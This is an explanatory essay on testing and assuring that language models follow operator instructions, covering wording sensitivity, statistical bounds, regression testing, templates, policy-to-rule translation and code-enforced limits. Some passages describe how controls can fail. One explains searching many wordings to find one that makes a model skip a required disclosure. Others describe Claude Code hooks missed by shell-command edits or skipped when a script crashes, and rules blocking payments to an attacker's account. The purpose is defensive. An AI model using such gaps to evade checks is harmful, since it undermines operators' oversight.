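If a vendor offers five settings with three values each, operators can choose among 243 configurations, and the vendor can test all of them before release. It can't do the same for written instructions, because nobody can list them all. A vendor might measure how well its model follows one wording of the airline's weather rule, but the airline may use another wording, and the result may not hold for it. On Claude Sonnet 5, compliance with a single coding rule differed by 54 points between wordings.

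Real menus can be about this size. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes four adjustable traits: warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emojis. Each can be set to more, less or default, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*, so the traits alone allow 81 combinations. OpenAI also offers seven base styles, including the default, which brings the total to 567. These settings are for ChatGPT users, not operators, but an operator's menu for tone could look much the same.

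Running each of the 567 combinations 300 times would take 170,100 runs. Software testers often avoid testing every combination by covering combinations of only a few settings at a time. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that one or two parameters cause most software failures, so a set of tests that includes every pair of values should catch most of them. For five settings with three values each, 11 well-chosen configurations include every pair. However, NIST's evidence comes from ordinary software, where a fault often appears every time its conditions are met. Detecting a small drop in a model's compliance would still take many runs of each of the 11 configurations.

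### Replies to the argument

An airline deploys one exact wording of its weather rule, and it can test that wording. Suppose it runs 300 conversations that resemble its real traffic and the model never breaks the rule. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean runs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the airline can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. A vendor that got the same result for one of the 243 configurations could draw the same conclusion. As long as the text stays the same, free text is no harder to assure than a setting, although the operator has to pay for the tests itself.

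Neither test would reveal much about rare failures. A service with a million conversations a month and a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would have about 100 failures, but 300 test runs would have a 97% chance of finding none. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated how likely each test query was to produce an unwanted behavior. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as they added queries, and they used the trend to forecast failures for up to about 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

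Some settings also resemble instructions more than they appear to. Claude Code has a menu of output styles, such as Concise and Explanatory, each of which is a set of instructions that the software sends with every request. Anthropic warns that "nothing enforces it". In the forum thread *Verbosity Low not working with Reasoning None + GPT 5.1 API*, a developer claims that GPT-5.1 receives its verbosity setting as a line of hidden text with a number from 1 to 10, where low is 1, medium is 2 and high is 5. OpenAI has not confirmed this, but if it's true, the model has to interpret that line like any other.

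Whatever the mechanism, a setting doesn't fully determine what the model does. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Effort* calls the effort level "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", because Claude still thinks at low effort if a problem is hard enough. One setting can affect several behaviors. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that effort also changes how many files the agent reads, how much it verifies and how far it gets before checking in with the user. In ChatGPT, a saved memory or an instruction during the conversation can override the chosen style. A vendor's results for 243 configurations therefore hold only for the kinds of messages it tested.

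A closed list of values prevents only some mistakes. If someone types `explanatory` instead of `Explanatory` in a Claude Code settings file, they get the default style. A company can also pick the wrong value, as Anthropic did when it lowered Claude Code's default effort.

The biggest drawback of settings is how little they can express. No vendor is likely to offer a switch for an airline's weather rule. Even reply length often needs a written instruction. The effort setting barely changes the length of Claude Fable 5.2's replies, so Anthropic tells operators to use the prompt for length and tone. OpenAI has no setting for minimum length and also recommends using the prompt. Presets can include exceptions, but only the ones the vendor thought of. Claude Code's Concise style keeps security warnings at full length, but a company that also needs full-length refund terms would have to write its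 own instruction.

Fixed settings still have one advantage over free text, because the vendor's tests of a setting such as Concise are relevant to every customer who chooses it. Those customers all get the same hidden instructions, at least within one version of the software. An operator's own text gets tested only if that operator tests it. The advantage is smaller when operators combine settings with long system prompts of their own, since the vendor never tested those combinations.

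### Claims that wording effects weaken

Wording effects can undermine a vendor's general claim about its model, but they pose little threat to an operator's claim about a text it has tested on a particular model. If a vendor states that its model follows operators' formatting rules 95% of the time, the figure should come from testing a sample of the ways operators write such rules, not just one carefully written version.

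Editing the instructions without retesting them is also a problem, because the old results apply to the old text and the new text could work much better or worse.

Moving to a new model raises the same doubt about every line at once, and operators can't put off the move forever. *AI Assurance* (2026) estimates that providers retire models within 12 to 18 months of general release, and recommends re-validating every prompt when the model changes. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says that GPT-6 Astra follows instructions better than earlier models but can also be more sensitive to instructions in files such as AGENTS.md. A stale line that the old model ignored could therefore affect the new one. OpenAI strongly recommends auditing these files.

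Settings also need retesting when the model changes. Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium effort and Opus 5 to high, so a request that doesn't specify an effort level runs one level lower on Opus 5.5. Sonnet 5.5 and Sonnet 5 have the same level names, but the same level doesn't produce the same amount of thinking on both. A setting can also become unavailable. Developers have to remove the temperature parameter when they use GPT-6 with reasoning on, and GPT-6 Astra has no option to turn reasoning off.

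### Testing a random sample of wordings

A vendor can't test every wording, but it can test a random sample. Suppose a share p of all wordings are bad. The chance that n randomly drawn wordings include no bad one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the share of bad wordings when the test finds none:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of the 60 wordings tested produces a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 4.9%. With 300 wordings and no failures, it is 1.0%. The usual margin-of-error formula doesn't work here because it gives a margin of zero when there are no failures. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against such bell-curve approximations when a test has fewer than a few hundred data points.

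The bound assumes the test classifies each wording correctly, which takes many runs. Suppose a wording passes if the model complies in at least 90% of its runs. The table shows what happens with 60 wordings if a good wording has a true compliance rate of 95% and a bad one has 85%.

| Runs per wording | Total runs | Chance that a bad wording passes | Upper bound on bad share if all 60 pass | Chance that at least one fails when all 60 are good |
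|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 600 | 54% | 10.7% | over 99% |
| 100 | 6,000 | 10% | 5.4% | 50% |
| 300 | 18,000 | under 1% | 4.9% | under 1% |

With ten runs per wording, more than half of the bad wordings pass, and a vendor whose wordings were all good would still almost never finish the test without a failure.

The bound also applies only to the population that the wordings came from. If the vendor has a language model write 60 paraphrases, the result covers paraphrases by that model, which may be tidier than the instructions operators write. A sample of real system prompts would be better, but it would include different requests as well as different wordings of the same request. The wordings must also be sampled independently. Sixty paraphrases that all begin with "Please ensure that" provide much less evidence than 60 separate attempts to write the rule.

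Finally, the bound covers operators who choose a wording without looking for one that fails. If 1% of wordings fail, someone who tries 300 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one that does. An operator that wants a model to skip a required disclosure, for example, could search this way, and would probably need fewer tries if it learned from each attempt.

In Aithos's insider-trading test, Claude Sonnet 4 refused under all 200 variants, so the upper bound on the share of bad wordings is about 1.5%. A "bad" wording here must mean one that leads to a violation in at least about 3% of runs. The bound covers only the kind of variants that Aithos's method generates for this scenario.

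### Estimating the spread for less, and reporting the worst wording

A full test of many wordings requires many runs. Testing 100 wordings on 500 user requests takes 50,000 runs, even with one run per combination.

Multi-prompt estimation requires fewer runs because it tests only some of the combinations. In a simple version, the tester runs each wording on a different random 25 of the 500 requests, for 2,500 runs in all. The tester then fits a statistical model to the results to estimate each wording's quality and each request's difficulty. The model adjusts for wordings that happened to get harder requests. The tester can then estimate every wording's average over all 500 requests and the spread of those averages.

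Testing each wording on fewer requests works only if the wordings' relative quality is roughly the same across requests. If one wording fails only when customers write in Spanish, and two of the 25 requests used to test it are in Spanish, the estimate will be poor. The method is therefore better for estimating the overall spread in quality across wordings than for finding rare failures of a particular kind.

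A vendor should report more than the average, because each operator gets the results of its own wording. In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) tested each user request in its original wording and in ten human-checked paraphrases. An LLM judge compared each answer with one from GPT-4. Llama 2 70B scored 29.2% on average, 9.4% on the lowest-scoring wording of each request, and 54.9% on the highest-scoring.

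These gaps overstate what an operator would see, because Cao and colleagues picked the worst wording separately for each request, whereas an operator uses one text for all requests. Taking the lowest of 11 scores also tends to pick out unlucky runs. The models tested are also old. The more lasting finding may be that the worst wordings were hard to predict. Different models rarely had the same worst wording, even within the Llama family, and neither how natural a prompt was to a model nor the model's internal activations reliably identified the bad ones.

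The worst score has the same weakness as the range, because it can only fall as a tester adds wordings. Results are easier to compare when the tester reports the score that 95% of wordings reach or exceed, along with the number tested, but estimating that score takes far more than ten wordings.

### Retesting after every edit

A regression test reruns a fixed set of cases after a change and compares the results with the old ones. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen set that includes the product's main tasks and its past failures. The tests run automatically when the model, the prompt template or the documents behind the product change. They check for broken constraints, such as weaker refusals, rather than requiring identical text.

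Perhaps few teams automatically test the behavior their prompts produce. In *Instruction Bleed*, Lin and Liu (2026) looked at four open-source agent systems built largely from prompts and found that none did. They then tested how editing one part of a prompt affects another part. Their test agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated from 1 to 5 how well a résumé matched each of 12 job descriptions. They ran each version of the prompt three times per job.

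Adding an irrelevant category to a shared rules file raised the average rating by 0.17 points (95% interval 0.03 to 0.31). Adding 200 lines about evaluating recipes had no detectable effect. Neither did changing the headings and section order, which was the closest of the three edits to an equivalent rewording. None of the edits changed any of the agent's recommendations, so a test that checked only those would have missed the shift in ratings.

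This is weak evidence that unrelated edits matter. Only eight of the 12 jobs got higher ratings, and at least that many would rise by chance about 19% of the time. The category also went into a table that the rating uses fairly directly, so the edit wasn't entirely unrelated. The experiment better supports retesting the whole agent after an edit, not just the edited part.

The main difficulty is the number of runs needed. Detecting a drop of a few points can take thousands of independent runs per version, and repeated runs of the same test case are not independent. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, notes that accounting for this can make standard errors more than three times as large. When the error is three times as large, 900 runs give only as much information as 100 independent ones. Adding new test cases usually helps more than rerunning old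 ones.

*CASPER* (2026) tries to save time by choosing which tests to run first after a change. Its test data include two real revisions of a coding agent's prompt, one of which replaced text commands with tool calls. Starting with the tests most likely to fail finds serious problems sooner, but a team that stops early will know less about small drops in performance across all its tasks.

### Approved templates

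A company can also limit how many wordings it uses. OpenAI advises startups to lock prompts that work reliably into templates or a shared library, and to revisit them periodically. A template might read "Keep answers to [two, three, five] sentences unless the user asks for more." Like a fixed setting, this template has only a few versions, so the company can test all three, but it still allows longer answers when users ask for them. If the slot accepted any text, the company could not test every version.

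The work of using templates is mostly maintenance. Somebody has to approve each template and retest it on every new model, and since the best wording differs between models, a company that uses several may need several versions. The main support for templates is the evidence that wording matters, since no published experiment seems to compare companies that use them with companies that don't.

Combining templates also multiplies the number of possible prompts. If operators can include or leave out each of 20 approved lines, they can assemble 2²⁰, or over a million, different prompts. Eight well-chosen prompts would be enough to include, for every pair of lines, at least one prompt with both, one with each line but not the other, and one with neither. Slight interference between two lines would still be hard to detect.

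### Translating written policies into rules

In another approach, the operator writes free text and a language model translates it into rules that software can apply. The operator can then inspect the rules and keep them fixed, even if someone later rewords the original text.

*From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) does this for an assistant in a car. In one example, a policy requires closing any window that is more than 20% open. The software reads the four window positions (25, 100, 0 and 10) and determines that the assistant must close the first two. If it can't check that a rule produces a valid command, the rule becomes advice to the model. But the translation happens at the start of each conversation, so an error could affect one driver and not the next. Translating once and reviewing the result would avoid that.

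Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, measured how often their software goes wrong when it translates a customer-service policy into rules that allow or block an agent's actions, such as changing a booking. Before the rules took effect, automatic checks repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for an airline and 13% of those for a shop. One rule, taken from an instruction to authenticate users before any action, blocked even the two lookups needed to authenticate them.

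Some errors appear only in use. In a domain that Yu and colleagues used for development, one rule would have blocked 95.9% of the relevant actions in conversations where the agent had done its task correctly. They found the error by replaying old conversations, which requires no new model calls.

Whoever translates the policy into rules also has to decide what the policy means. Without the rules, 66.3% of the airline agent's changes to bookings and other records violated the policy, but only 36.8% did under a looser reading that lets one confirmation from the customer cover a batch of changes.

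### Enforcing limits in code

When code enforces a rule, whether a forbidden action goes through no longer depends on how the model interprets the prompt. In tests by Yu and colleagues, enforcing the rules this way cut the share of changes that violated the policy to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. They used a small open model, so stronger agents may start from lower rates.

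*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested four such checks, written by hand for a simulated airline. One blocks a cancellation unless the fare, timing, insurance and flight status allow it. With the checks, GPT-4o mini's success rate on 50 tasks rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a second experiment with new random seeds found nearly the same gain. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but this experiment was not repeated, and the 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points. Both models now have much stronger successors.

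The cancellation check accounted for nearly all of GPT-4o mini's gain and was right all 161 times it blocked an action. Another check was right only 5% of the time. Code applies even a bad rule consistently, so each check needs its own test. The checks added little in a simulated shop whose booking-style tools already rejected forbidden actions.

Blocking actions can also stop legitimate work. In a banking test, the rules that Yu and colleagues compiled stopped every payment to an attacker's account, but the agent's success on ordinary tasks fell from 79.2% to 70.8%. With only 16 tasks, the fall could be due to chance. The rules blocked one payment for a real bill because the policy allowed payments only to payees the user had named or already paid, and this payee's account number appeared only in the bill.

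Controls written in code can have gaps too. Claude Code lets developers attach scripts, called hooks, that run at fixed points and can block an action. A hook that runs only on the file-editing tools won't catch a change the agent makes to a file through a shell command, even though Anthropic describes hooks as "deterministic control". If a hook script crashes, the action usually goes ahead. Anthropic recommends permission rules over hooks for firm prohibitions.

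Some limits on text are just as easy to enforce. A cap on output tokens (the pieces of text a model produces) always holds, although it can cut off an answer mid-sentence. Code is much less useful for rules that depend on meaning. An airline could block every reply that contains the word "weather", but that would also block an explanation that bad weather canceled yesterday's flight and would let through "It's pouring in Boston".
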